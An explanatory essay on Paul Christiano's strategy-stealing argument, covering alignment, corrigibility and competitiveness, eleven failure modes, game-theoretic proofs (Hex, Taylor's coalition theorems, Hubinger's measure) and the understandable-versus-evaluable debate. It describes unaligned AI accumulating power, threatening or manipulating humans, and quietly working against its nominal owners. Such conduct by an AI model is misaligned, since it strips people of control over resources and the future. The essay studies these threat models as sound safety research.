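# The strategy-stealing argument and AI limited to actions humans can understand

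## What is the strategy-stealing argument, and what is it for?

The strategy-stealing argument comes from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing large-scale harm. It concerns a future in which some powerful AI systems pursue goals that humans do not share. Suppose that humans then hold most of the world's resources and have equally capable AI that tries to do what they want. They could match whatever the other systems do to gain power, and would keep most of the influence over the future, roughly in proportion to the resources they started with. Paul Christiano put the argument in the form that people now discuss in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, where other researchers questioned it at length in the comments.

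### From 99% of resources to 99% of the future

Christiano opens with a division of the world. Unaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its users do not share, controls 1% of resources, and humans control the remaining 99%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources then go to things that humans like, in expectation. Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, had argued for this conclusion with theorems about coalitions in games, and Christiano restates her reasoning informally:

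1. The humans divide into 99 groups, each with 1% of the world's resources. Every group is now the same size as the AI.
2. Each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does.
3. The contest therefore has 100 players with equal resources and equal skill. Nothing favours the AI over any of the other 99, so by symmetry each player can expect the same share of influence over the future.
4. The shares add up to the whole, so each one is 1/100, and the humans together can expect 99 × 1/100, or 99%.

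The result is an average. If the contest ended with a single winner, each player would have a 1% chance of winning, and humanity would run a 1% risk of losing everything. If the players divided the future among themselves, humanity would hold 99% of it for certain. Humanity's expected share is the same in both cases, but most people would much prefer the division.

The 99 groups are only a way to establish a minimum, and humans do not actually have to split up. If they could secure 99% of the influence while acting separately, they could presumably do at least as well together, and they might do better by joining forces against the AI. The 99% figure is only an example. Humans with three quarters of all resources could form three groups, each as large as the AI, and expect three quarters of the influence. The argument assumes that humans hold the majority of resources without explaining how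 they get it. This assumption fits best with a world in which people have mostly learned to build AI that serves them, while a few unaligned systems appear through accident or malice.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that each human group can be as effective as the AI, which Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for every strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of about the same size has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence.

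### Flexible influence, and what "stealing" means

Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to do with it. Money, computing power and political standing are flexible. A factory that can make only one product is much less flexible.

Humans need flexible influence because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, the stock example of a misaligned goal, could commit resources to paperclips at once. Christiano told Daniel Filan (2021) in an interview that humans still have to work out how they should live together and what they would like to do with the universe. They would fall behind if they had to settle those questions before competing, and they might be stuck with a bad answer if they rushed. Under the argument, they can instead gather influence now and decide later what to use it for.

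This also means that humans cannot copy an unaligned AI's plan exactly, because the plan serves the AI's goal, such as making paperclips, and not what humans want. In the discussion of the essay, Christiano accepted this point and described the assumption as the claim that a good plan for having one particular kind of long-term impact can be translated into a good plan for acquiring flexible influence.

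The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory, where a proof may proceed by letting one player adopt a strategy that was available to the other. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI risk, warned in the comments that some readers took "stealing" to mean literal theft. Humans only need access to an equally good strategy, which they could have without spying on the unaligned AI or learning its plans. For example, if the unaligned AI's best route to power is to found a profitable company, the humans' own AI, being equally capable, can find that sort of opportunity by itself and found a similar company whose profits go to its users.

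The company example also shows why Christiano treats the assumption as a reasonable default. Most of what an actor would gather to shape the distant future is useful for almost any goal. A paperclip-maximising AI and a human charity both benefit from money, energy and computers, and can acquire them by much the same means. Their plans differ only at the end, when they use those resources. A strategy is harder to steal to the extent that it favours particular values from the start. Christiano presumes that stealing works and then looks for such exceptions.

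### What the assumption is for

Dai asked what kind of assumption this was, because Christiano seemed to him to be recommending that people work to make the statement true more than supposing that it was true. Dai noted that this recommendation is sound only if matching the unaligned AI's influence would give humans most of what they want, and if getting into a position to match it is not too hard. Otherwise, effort would be better directed elsewhere, for example toward getting governments to coordinate so that nobody builds unaligned AI.

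Christiano replied that he had meant an assumption made for the sake of argument. A researcher with a proposal for building safe AI could argue that, under the strategy-stealing assumption, this AI would lead to an acceptable outcome. He agreed that the research goal of making the assumption true deserved a better name. Dai's follow-up question exposed a gap between the assumption, which Christiano defined in terms of influence, and the conclusion people want, which is about how well the future goes. A group with 99% of the influence might still use it badly, or might find that the best opportunities had passed while it was deciding. Concluding that the outcome will be good therefore also requires believing that humans will eventually use their influence well.

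Given that belief, if the argument holds, it is enough for an AI to be aligned and competitive. Without the argument, one might think that a safe AI must know what is good so that it can steer the future correctly, which would require answers to questions that moral philosophers have not settled.

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. Christiano's model is a human assistant who makes an honest effort. If she buys apples because she believes her employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges, she has made a mistake but is still aligned, because she was trying to get what the employer wanted. The definition concerns an AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability, so an aligned AI may misread an instruction, overlook a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI by accident. Christiano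 separates the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing from the problem of finding out what the right thing is. He concedes that the definition is imprecise, since it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine and even less clear what it means for a person to want something.

An AI that is aligned in this sense could still lose if it is less capable than its rivals, so the second requirement is that it be competitive. An AI is competitive if it is about as effective at gaining influence as the best unaligned AI that someone could build with the same resources. Without competitiveness, the 99 groups in the 99-to-1 example would match the unaligned AI in size but not in skill. In *Desiderata for AI Alignment*, an earlier essay on research priorities, Christiano had already asked for methods that are secure, competitive and scalable, and he thought most research programmes very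 unlikely to deliver all three.

Competitiveness also matters because users have to be willing to rely on the safe system. When Filan asked why people could not take work back from AI systems that served them badly, Christiano answered that they might have nothing else to delegate it to. If delegating to AI is by far the most efficient way to work, anyone who opts out is at a serious disadvantage, and persuading everyone to opt out together is a hard coordination problem. An aligned AI that did the same work equally well would give them an alternative.

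An overseer is the person who judges what an AI proposes to do, sometimes with help from other AI systems. An AI is corrigible if it is disposed to keep its users informed, in control, and able to correct or stop it. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano says he would want such an AI to help him find out whether he built the right AI, fix any mistakes, avoid unpleasant surprises, clarify his preferences, and acquire resources while staying in effective control of them. On this account, a corrigible AI needs no special mechanism to make it accept an off switch. It turns off when the overseer presses the button because that is what the overseer prefers.

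Corrigibility matters to the argument because users need effective control of the resources their AI acquires. If an AI wins its users a great deal of money and computing power but they can no longer direct it, the influence belongs to the AI, even if the users legally own those resources. Competitiveness determines how much influence the AI gains, and corrigibility keeps that influence under human control until people have decided what they want. In the comments on the 2019 essay, Christiano gave an example of the kind of wish he expected an AI to serve: "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". An AI can make progress on that without knowing what its user will finally want.

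Christiano also argues that corrigibility tolerates error better than a fixed set of values. An AI that acted on a slightly wrong understanding of human values would pass the error on to any successor it built. A corrigible AI with the same understanding would know that its overseer wanted it improved, and would help to improve it. He compares the first case to walking along a balance beam and the second to walking along the bottom of a ravine. The comparison is informal, and he calls the essay rambling, but it explains why he is content with a lower target than some of his colleagues.

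Paul Christiano set a lower bar for success than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older organisation that is far more pessimistic about AI. He explained the difference in *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview that the research group AI Impacts recorded in August 2019, a month before the essay appeared. Success for MIRI, as he described it, involves settling a list of future challenges, including what happens when one AI builds the next. He hoped only to leave the intelligences that come after us, which he expected to be mostly AIs, in a situation roughly as good as our own, because they would be smarter than we are and could take on the later problems themselves.

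On competitiveness, though, Christiano demands more than MIRI does. Researchers at MIRI had proposed testing whether an AI could copy a strawberry without disturbing much else. Christiano remarked that this test makes it easy to overlook whether the AI is as good as its rivals, because it makes little sense to ask who makes an identical strawberry best. He called competitiveness a key requirement and thought that MIRI was more willing to settle for an AI that does one thing. This difference follows from their aims. An AI that could remove the danger by performing one decisive task would not need to keep pace with rivals. Under Christiano's plan, aligned and unaligned systems coexist for a long time, so the aligned ones have to stay competitive.

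### Eleven ways the assumption could fail

Most of the 2019 essay is a list of reasons why humans might be unable to match an unaligned AI:

1. Alignment is difficult, so people can build smart AI but cannot get it to serve them.
2. Values drift from one generation to the next, and people today have little power to make their descendants share their own.
3. Similar alignment problems arise outside AI, for instance with institutions that serve some values more readily than others.
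4. Humans are fragile. They need to stay alive, so an AI can threaten them in ways that they cannot threaten it.
5. Human minds are fragile too. If an AI serves whatever its user wants, an enemy can subvert it by manipulating the user.
6. Persuasion may be lopsided, because some positions are easier to argue for than others.
7. When powerful groups bargain, the result may depend on what they value as well as on what they own.
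8. Reckless actors may gain ground by running risks of catastrophe that others refuse to run.
9. Actors whose values are simple to state may find it easier to unite.
10. If civilisations like ours also exist inside simulations, the best strategies could change in ways that are hard to foresee.
11. Humans care about many things besides the distant future, and spend their resources accordingly.

Christiano considers the difficulty of alignment the most important of these. If every smart AI that people knew how to build wanted paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who wanted paperclips but useless to everyone else. Humans would then be unable to steal the most valuable strategy in the world.

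In his conversation with Filan, Christiano described a very rich person who has a fortune on paper and gives instructions to subordinates, but nothing he asks for ever seems to happen, and he can't find out whom to hold responsible. Humans whose AI systems do not serve them could be in that position, legally owning 99% of everything while the systems that run it work towards something else. Christiano also compared it to having ten bad employees for every living person. Humans might not notice until too late, when the systems would be strong enough to prevent any change. In 2021, he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% to 20% worse in expectation, with a loss close to 100% if alignment fails as badly as it can.

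The last item on the list led to a dispute about how large a gap there can be before the argument fails. For example, if humans devote only a tenth of their resources to the long-run future while the AI devotes everything, the contest is between 9.9 units and 1 unit, and the AI's expected share rises from 1% to about 9%. Christiano called this a one-time advantage that leaves the basic dynamics unchanged. Dai found that too glib, because people who had thought longer might wish they had given the distant future far more weight, and even one such loss could eliminate much of the universe's potential value. Christiano answered that he also worried about people neglecting the long term. He added that the essay should probably have included another failure, in which people hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

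The list makes it hard to claim that the assumption is strictly true, and Christiano claims only that it is a good enough approximation to reason with. That seems fair for most of the entries, because they describe particular advantages that humans could try to measure and reduce, for example by protecting themselves from engineered diseases or saving more for the future.

In the comments, readers raised the limits of human understanding, which are not among the eleven. Dai observed that people may be unable to steal a complex or subtle strategy they cannot understand, and that an AI that defers to them could be limited in the same way.

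## What do the formal versions of the argument prove?

Dai's worry about strategies that people cannot understand is easier to assess using the mathematics behind the argument, because a proof's assumptions are explicit. Three pieces of formal work are relevant, but none proves that the strategy-stealing assumption holds in the real world. They are a proof about board games that gave the argument its name; Jessica Taylor's theorems about coalitions, which Christiano relied on; and a definition that the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed in 2020.

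### Nash's proof for Hex

Hex is a game for two players on a rhombus of hexagonal cells. The players take turns to place a stone of their own colour on any empty cell. White tries to connect the top of the board to the bottom with an unbroken chain of white stones, and Black tries to connect the left side to the right. The mathematician John Nash, who rediscovered the game at Princeton in 1948, observed that the first player can always win. A strategy here means a complete plan, with a reply to anything the opponent might do, and a winning strategy is one that wins against every opponent. Lagarias and Sleator, in *Who Wins Misère Hex?*, set out the proof, which goes as follows:

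1. A full board always contains a winning chain for one player, so the game cannot end in a draw. Since it is also finite, one of the two players must have a winning strategy.
2. Suppose that the second player has it.
3. The first player puts a stone anywhere and then imagines that the cell is still empty. In this imagined game the opponent moves first, so the first player can follow the second player's winning strategy.
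4. If the strategy calls for a stone on the cell that already holds the extra one, the first player picks any other empty cell and imagines that one to be empty instead.
5. The strategy wins the imagined game. The real board differs only in having one more of the first player's stones, which cannot break a chain, so the first player wins the real game too.
6. Two opponents cannot both have winning strategies. The supposition in step 2 is therefore false, and the first player has the winning strategy.

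Step 3 does not account for the players trying to connect different sides. *Infinite Hex is a draw* (2022) addresses this by having the first player swap the colours and reflect the board, which turns one player's winning positions into exactly the other's. The proof would not work if the board were longer in one direction than in the other, because no reflection would do this.

The proof therefore requires that both players have the same moves available with the same results, and that an extra move never hurts. In games that can end in a draw, such as noughts and crosses, the same reasoning shows only that the second player cannot force a win.

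In Go, the first condition usually fails. Players may pass, so the first player could pass on the empty board and then use any winning strategy that the second player had. But since the 1930s, the second player has typically received extra points, called komi, as compensation for moving later. A first player who passes takes over the second player's position without those points, so a strategy that wins only because of them would no longer win.

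Chess fails the second condition. In some positions, which chess players call zugzwang, the player to move would rather pass because every move makes their position worse. White therefore can't assume that moving first does no harm, and nobody knows how chess would end with perfect play. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, pointed out that if the rules allowed passing, the argument would work and White could be sure of at least a draw.

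Lagarias and Sleator study a version of Hex in which the player who completes a chain loses. The game is still symmetric, but an extra stone may now hurt the player who has it. They prove that the first player can force a win if the board has an even number of cells along each side, and the second player can if the number is odd. A symmetric game can therefore favour the player who moves second.

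### A strategy that exists but that nobody knows

Nash's proof shows that the first player in Hex has a winning strategy, but not what it is. According to *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020), that strategy was known only for boards of up to 10 cells a side, and the smallest classic size is 11. Henderson and Hayward found an explicit strategy for the 11×11 board, but it requires Black to start with two stones instead of one, a head start the first player does not need in theory. Their method needs roughly one stone for every six rows, so three stones are enough for up to 17 rows. *On 3-terminal positions in Hex* (2025) adds another winning two-stone opening for the 11×11 board.

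*Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) shows that there is probably no fast, general method for extracting a winning strategy from a strategy-stealing proof. It proves that finding a winning first move is PSPACE-hard in a broad class of games like Hex, in which two players with equivalent sets of winning positions take turns claiming items. This means that finding the move is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and computer scientists generally believe that the hardest of those problems have no fast solution. The result holds even when draws are impossible and a winning first move therefore exists.

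A construction in the same paper shows the difficulty. It starts with any game that cannot end in a draw and adds an opening move in which the first player chooses which side to play. The first player can then always win, because one of the two sides has a winning strategy. But to choose correctly, the player must work out which side that is, which may be very hard. The hardness result is about a whole class of games, and some games in it are easy. In one, players claim links in a network where every point connects to every other, so all first moves are equivalent.

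With AI too, people could know that a good strategy exists and have no way to find it. Dai asked how an aligned AI, busy with its users' short-term requests, would find the strategy of an unaligned AI that plans for the long term. Christiano replied that alignment is supposed to provide a procedure for finding strategies that works as well as the unaligned AI's. Nash's proof contains no such procedure, so the argument about AI must get one from somewhere else.

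### Taylor's theorems about coalitions

Nash's proof also concerns two players who take turns, one of whom wins outright. In the contest Christiano describes, many parties act at the same time and may end up sharing the future. *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021), a post that Hubinger supervised, makes this point and concludes that the board-game concept basically never applies directly to the AI scenarios people use it for. Taylor's theorems fit those scenarios better.

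In a unit-sum game, each of n players chooses an action. The actions, together with a fact about the environment that nobody controls, determine each player's share. No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1. The game is symmetric if players who swap actions also swap shares. A coalition is a group of players who jointly choose a policy, which is a probability distribution over their combined actions. For instance, they could toss one coin and all act on the result.

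Read literally, the formula for symmetry in Taylor's post is stricter than the ordinary meaning of symmetry. It omits an inverse permutation, an error that *Notions of Anonymity, Fairness and Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games* (2013) also finds in a 1986 economics paper by Dasgupta and Maskin. *Some Structure Properties of Finite Normal-Form Games* (2019) shows that the faulty and correct formulas agree for two players but not for three or more. With three or more players, the faulty formula would force all players to receive the same share whatever they did, which would make Theorem 1 below false and Theorem 2 trivial. Taylor's proofs rely on the ordinary meaning and are sound under it.

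**Theorem 1.** For any number of players n, and any positive number ε, however small, some symmetric unit-sum game lets every coalition of more than half the players secure an expected share of 1 − ε or more.

The proof is an example in which every player names a number from 1 to k, and those who named the most popular number split everything equally. The majority coalition picks a number at random and all its members name it, which guarantees that it is the most popular. An outsider has a 1 in k chance of guessing it. With five players, ten numbers and a coalition of three, the two outsiders do best by naming different numbers. One of them then guesses right with probability 1/5 and receives a quarter of the total, so the outsiders together expect 5%, although they are 40% of the players. Their share approaches zero as k grows. A minority therefore has no general way to secure even a small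 part of the total, and Taylor looked only for strategies that work for majorities.

**Theorem 2.** Suppose that a coalition has at least a fraction (k − 1)/k of the players in a symmetric unit-sum game, for some whole number k greater than 1. Then, given the other coalitions' policies, it has a policy that gets it at least (k − 1)/k of the shares in expectation, whatever the environment is like.

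The proof treats all the other players as one minority coalition. The majority is large enough to form k − 1 groups of the minority's size, and any players left over can do anything. Each group draws independently from the minority's policy. The minority and these k − 1 groups are the same size and behave in the same way, so by symmetry they all have the same expected share. That share can be at most 1/k, which leaves at least (k − 1)/k for the majority. With k = 100, the majority's k − 1 groups are the 99 human groups in Christiano's informal argument.

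Suppose six players are looking for gold, which lies in either the north valley or the south valley. Each player goes to one valley, and those who choose correctly share the gold equally. If nobody does, all six share it equally, so the shares still add up to 1. Two players form a minority and travel together, going north with probability 0.9 and south with probability 0.1. The other four players are two thirds of the total, so k is 3. They form two pairs, and each pair chooses a valley independently with the same probabilities.

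If the gold is in the north, the minority pair goes there with probability 0.9. It then finds both other pairs there with probability 0.81 and gets a third of the gold, finds one of them with probability 0.18 and gets half, or finds neither with probability 0.01 and gets everything. Its expected share from these cases is 0.9 × (0.27 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.333. Nobody goes north with probability 0.001, which adds a third of 0.001 and brings the total to exactly 1/3. If the gold is in the south, all three pairs usually go the wrong way, but the minority's expected share is again exactly 1/3. The four majority players therefore expect 2/3 in either case, even though they know nothing about where the gold is. Copying protects them only because they are wrong as often as the minority is.

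### Theorem 2 takes the rival's policy as given

The majority in Theorem 2 chooses its policy after learning the others' policies, though it doesn't need to know how their random draws turn out. If the four gold-seekers did not know the minority's policy, they could be sure of only half the gold instead of two thirds. Their best plan would be to send two players to each valley, and they would get only half if the minority went to the right valley, by luck or because it knew which one that was. *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* also cites this prior knowledge as one reason the theorem only weakly supports Christiano's model.

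Taylor acknowledged that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. But the majority needs no more coordination than the minority already has, because only players in the same group have to share a random draw. She saw a major problem in applying the game to the real world, where the best way to gain resources depends on where a player is and what it has. An action in the game therefore has to represent a general method for turning circumstances into a plan. It is not obvious how to infer such a method from a rival's behaviour, and she left the question open.

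Christiano's informal version does not require observing the rival, because it assumes that an equally capable AI would find an equally good strategy on its own. This assumption about what AI systems can do is plausible, but Theorem 2 does not establish it.

### How a majority can lose

A reader of Taylor's post remarked that Theorem 2 might be less impressive than it looked. Subtracting 1/n from every share turns a unit-sum game into a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always another's loss. The theorem would then seem to mean only that a majority never has to lose a symmetric zero-sum game. The reader soon withdrew the remark, because a majority sometimes does have to lose, as a follow-up post on the forum LessWrong shows with this game:

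Five players each choose red or blue. Those who choose the less popular colour win, and each of the others pays 1, which the winners split equally. Two of the players form a coalition and agree that one will choose red and the other blue. The remaining three have only two kinds of reply:

- If all three choose the same colour, say blue, there are four blues and one red. The player who chose red collects 4 and their partner pays 1. The pair gains 3, and the three lose 3.
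- If two choose blue and one chooses red, there are three blues and two reds. Each red player collects 1.5 and each blue player pays 1. The pair gains 0.5, and the three lose 0.5.

The three lose even if they can see the pair's choices before making their own. Two of them can copy the pair and do just as well, but the third has no partner and must pay both pairs.

This is consistent with Theorem 2. Adding 1 to every result and dividing by 5 turns the game into a unit-sum game, in which the three players get (3 − 0.5)/5, or one half. They are 60% of the players, which is between 1/2 and 2/3, so the theorem guarantees them only one half. With more colours, the gap between a coalition's share of the players and its share of the total can be slightly wider. With ten colours, a coalition of 19 players out of 29, or about 66%, also gets no more than half.

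For the argument about AI, the effect is serious only if the two sides have similar amounts of resources. Humans with 60% of all resources would have a guarantee of 50%. If an unaligned AI held 1.5%, the humans' guarantee would be 65/66, just under their 98.5% share of resources.

The unit-sum condition is harder to meet, because shares that always add up to 1 rule out a catastrophe in which everyone loses. A small game from a more recent forum discussion shows what can go wrong. At most one of two players, A and B, can win. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and mutual defeat at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and otherwise makes both players lose. If A passes, B gets the same three options, and if B passes too, each wins with probability 1/2.

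B would press the button, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than the 1.5 it expects from passing. A can predict this, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, pressing the button is worth 1.8, and surrendering is worth 2. A therefore surrenders, even though it had the same button. B's threat is credible because B considers a catastrophe no worse than an ordinary defeat. A cannot copy that threat without giving up its own values. Some defenders of the argument reply that if alignment were completely solved, the contest would be close to unit-sum for anyone who cares mainly about long-run resources, because one side's gain would mostly be the other's loss. On that view, the formal result holds only approximately, and only to the extent that war and other shared disasters are unlikely.

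### Hubinger's measure of optimization power

Hubinger instead asked whether a single AI system, or a single way of training one, would be equally good at pursuing each of the many goals people could give it.

To compare goals, he used a common unit from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who had proposed measuring how good an action is by how rare such actions are. If q is the probability that an action drawn at random from some starting distribution does at least as well as a given action, then the given action has −log₂ q bits of optimization power. For example, an action that only one random draw in 1,024 would match or beat has 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰.

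Hubinger extended the measure from single actions to whole AI models using a quantilizer, an imaginary system that picks at random from the best fraction q of all actions. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks from the top tenth, which is roughly like drawing ten random actions and keeping the best. A model's power for a given goal is −log₂ q for the most selective quantilizer it can match. (Hubinger's wording reverses this comparison, which would let q shrink towards zero.) For the starting distribution, he suggested a universal prior, which gives simpler policies more weight.

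A training procedure then counts as compatible with strategy-stealing if the power of the models it produces varies little from goal to goal. Hubinger measures this variation by the standard deviation across the goals that people might actually want an AI to pursue. Power depends on how small a share of the possible actions would serve a goal at least as well as the AI's, so an AI can be equally powerful at a hard goal and an easy one even if it achieves less on the hard one.

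In his example, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, has a powerful AI that always tries to do whatever he tells it, which makes it aligned in Christiano's sense. Pichai wants Google to make money, and presumably also wants his family to be safe, other people to be happy and the world to be in a good state. Current training methods work best for goals that are easy to measure, so the AI may be much better at making money than at improving the world. It might have 20 bits for profit and 10 for the state of the world, in which case its plan for profit would be as good as the best of a million random plans, and its plan for the world as good as the best of a thousand. Pichai might hand over more and more power because the profits are so good, without noticing that his other values are losing out, or he might be forced to by competition from companies with similar systems.

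A commenter pointed out that the measure needs a correction for the complexity of the goal. Suppose a planning program works equally well for every goal but has to contain a description of its goal in its code. A more complex goal makes the program longer, and longer programs have lower probability under a universal prior, so the same planner appears to have more power when its goal is complex. If the planner takes 1,000 bits to describe, its measured power would be about 1,100 bits with a 100-bit goal and 1,300 with a 300-bit goal. Subtracting the length of the goal's description gives 1,000 in both cases. Hubinger agreed that a correction for description length was a good idea. Another reader was less sure that the difference was spurious, since a program with a goal fixed in its code is not really compatible with strategy-stealing, even if people could easily make it compatible.

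Before he proposed this definition, Hubinger conceded in a forum discussion that he had been mixing two questions. One is whether an AI can match the strategies of the other agents in the world. The other is whether a single AI, copied many times and put to work for many different values, would favour some of those values. The 2020 definition covers only the second question. In the forum discussion, he expected the two to coincide in practice, because developers would probably copy the first powerful systems instead of designing new ones, so most early systems would have similar alignment properties.

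### What the imitator must be able to do

All three versions require the imitator to be able to carry out any strategy its rival can. In Hex, the first player must be free to place a stone wherever the second player's strategy would put one. In Taylor's proof, the majority's groups draw from the minority's policy, so every action in that policy must be available to them. In Hubinger's version, an AI that serves human values must be able to act on plans as good as those the same system would find for any other goal.

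Limiting an AI to actions that humans can understand takes some of these options away. If its rival has no such limit, the two sides have different moves and the contest is no longer symmetric. Theorem 2 does not apply to gold-seekers who may not go north when their rivals can, because they can't copy a policy that sends players north. The formal results provide no guarantee in this case, but they don't prove that the restricted side will lose. The size of the loss depends on what the missing actions were worth, which might be little.

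Hubinger's test can miss this handicap. Suppose the limit reduces an AI's power from 20 bits to 10 for every goal it might have. The variation across goals is still zero, so the system passes as compatible with strategy-stealing, even though an unrestricted rival with 20 bits chooses plans about a thousand times rarer.

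## What is the difference between understanding an action and evaluating it?

Limiting an AI to actions that humans can understand may be a severe or a mild restriction, depending on what "understand" means. It could mean that a user can follow the reasoning behind a plan herself, or only that she has a reliable way to find out whether the plan is good. Dai drew this distinction in the comments on Christiano's 2019 essay, while trying to clarify what sort of AI Christiano expected to keep up with an unaligned rival.

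### The dispute over short-term preferences

Christiano wanted an AI to act on its user's short-term preferences, which would normally include a preference that the AI stay corrigible. Dai thought this conflicted with competitiveness because people make mistakes about what to do next. An AI that goes along with those mistakes, he argued, will do worse than one that plans for the long term by itself, especially if there are unaligned systems to exploit them. Christiano answered that he meant broad wishes, such as the wish for flexible influence, not specific ones like an instruction to start a car company.

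Dai replied that Christiano's earlier essays described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected that Christiano was using the phrase in two senses, to mean narrow wishes when he argued that the AI would be safe and broad ones when he argued that it would be competitive. An AI that only schedules appointments is fairly easy to supervise, but it won't gain its user much influence.

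Issa Rice, who also found the exchange confusing, listed six ways preferences could be short or long and asked Christiano which he meant in each case. Christiano's answers are in the last column.

| What varies | Short | Long | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | The near future | The distant future | Short |
| What the AI optimises | The estimated value of the next action | An open-ended goal for the future | Short |
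| Amount of reflection | What the user wants now | What the user would want after much more thought | Long |
| Depth of search | A limited search that misses interesting consequences | A search that finds them | A separate matter: how good the AI is at optimising |
| De dicto or de re | The AI aims at "whatever the user wants", under that description | The AI aims at the particular things the user in fact wants | A separate matter: two senses of serving the same preferences |
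| Understandable or evaluable | The user can understand the rationale | The user can evaluate the rationale | Neither |

The fifth row uses the philosophical terms "de dicto" and "de re". The assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges is trying to get what her employer wants de dicto, but de re she is trying to get the wrong fruit. Rice was unsure whether this row differed from the second or third. For the sixth row, Rice guessed that Christiano meant "long", and also allowed for actions that are not even evaluable, because no procedure available to humans could score them.

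### Dai's two definitions

Rice credited the distinction between understandable and evaluable actions to Dai, who then adjusted it. In Rice's version, an action was understandable if a human could grasp its rationale without AI assistants, and evaluable if a human could judge it with their help. Dai separated what the human achieves from how much help the human gets.

Dai defined an action as understandable if the human comes to understand the AI's rationale within their own brain. Other AI systems may help by answering questions or giving video lectures. He defined an action as evaluable if the human runs, or takes part in, a procedure that scores how good the action is. The human doesn't necessarily gain a "holistic understanding" of the rationale this way.

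Suppose an AI advises its user to buy a loss-making shipping firm. Her assistants might spend a week teaching her about freight contracts until she sees why the firm will become valuable. The purchase is then understandable, even though she needed a lot of help. Alternatively, she could ask one assistant to check the accounts, another to estimate the chance of new regulations, and hundreds more to examine parts of those answers. She could then combine the results into a score of 0.9. She would then have evaluated the purchase and have good reason to make it, but she could not explain why the firm will become valuable. People can evaluate things without AI too, for example by testing a trading rule on twenty years of past prices with no idea why it works.

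Dai did not want to count "Chinese Room scenarios" as understanding. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes and follows the rules to write answers that read like a native speaker's. Searle concluded that the man does not understand any of the conversation.

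The user who combines her assistants' scores may be in the same position. If carrying out a procedure were enough to understand its result, every action she could evaluate this way would also be understandable, and Dai's distinction would disappear. Some philosophers reply to Searle that the man and his rulebook together understand Chinese, even if the man alone does not. Dai's definition avoids that dispute because it concerns only what the human grasps in their own brain. He conceded that the boundary gets fuzzy when the procedure involves other people. If forty specialists each grasp one part of the shipping plan, they hold the whole rationale between them, but no single person understands all of it.

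### Two essays that pointed in different directions

Dai said that two of Christiano's older essays had prompted the question. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano compares two versions of an AI that learns what its user wants. An ambitious value learner works out the user's preferences about very long-term outcomes. It could keep pursuing them if the user died tomorrow, and it might choose subgoals for the coming months that the user would never have chosen. A narrow value learner learns the subgoals the user already has, such as fixing a particular bug without introducing new bugs. It does not replace those subgoals with very different ones, though it may help correct "errors that I would be able to recognize as such".

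This passage gave Dai the idea of an AI that acts only for reasons its user can understand. The essay supports a weaker reading, since Christiano limits the AI to goals its user already has but puts no such limit on its methods. He suggests that it could pursue goals like acquiring resources "using all of its ingenuity", so it might fix the bug in a way that the user cannot follow.

Even so, Christiano shared some of Dai's worry. He observed that a sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than people can. In the long run, people will want it to do things in ways they would never have thought of, which goes far beyond correcting errors they can easily recognise.

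*What is narrow value learning?* also uses the term "narrow value learning" for any method that produces the behaviour we want in some narrow domain, without expecting that behaviour to carry over to new situations. The simplest such method is to have the AI imitate people. In this definition, "narrow" describes the range of situations the AI can handle, so an excellent chess engine whose moves nobody understands would seem to qualify.

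In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, by contrast, Christiano describes an AI that learns to propose actions a human operator would score highly after consulting AI assistants. He hoped that with this help she could judge a proposal as if she were as smart as the assistants. Dai took this to include actions whose rationale she can evaluate without necessarily understanding it. He thought this reading fitted strategy-stealing better, because an AI that performs only actions a human can understand "can't 'steal' a superhuman strategy". But this essay does not cleanly support evaluation without understanding either. The AI still has to explain its proposals, and Christiano lists the "requirement for human understanding" among the features that might significantly harm performance.

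Christiano answered that he did not use "understandable" and "evaluable" in this way, and that the essays concerned different designs. He saw narrow value learning mostly as one step in iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), his proposal for making AI more capable in rounds. In each round, a human and some AI assistants form a more capable overseer, and a new AI learns from that overseer. The new AI does not have to surpass its overseer, because the overseer improves each round.

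Christiano and Dai agreed that a narrow value learner, used as a complete AI, would probably not be aligned and competitive in a way that lets the strategy-stealing argument apply. But Christiano did not confirm Dai's guess that a competitive AI would take actions its users can evaluate but not understand, so the distinction should be credited to Dai rather than treated as part of Christiano's proposal.

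Part of the confusion was about vocabulary. Christiano first denied that he used "narrow" and "short-term" interchangeably, then found that he had done so in one post and apologised. Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA* later recorded that the two words mean different things.

### Short-term preferences-on-reflection

Christiano's term was short-term preferences-on-reflection, meaning what a user would want the AI to do now if the user had thought about it long and well. He contrasted these with preferences-as-elicited, which are roughly what the user would say if asked today. He drew this distinction because users often can't tell whether they are in control of a complicated situation. An AI that relied on their elicited preferences might only keep them feeling in control, so it has to serve the judgement they would reach with more thought.

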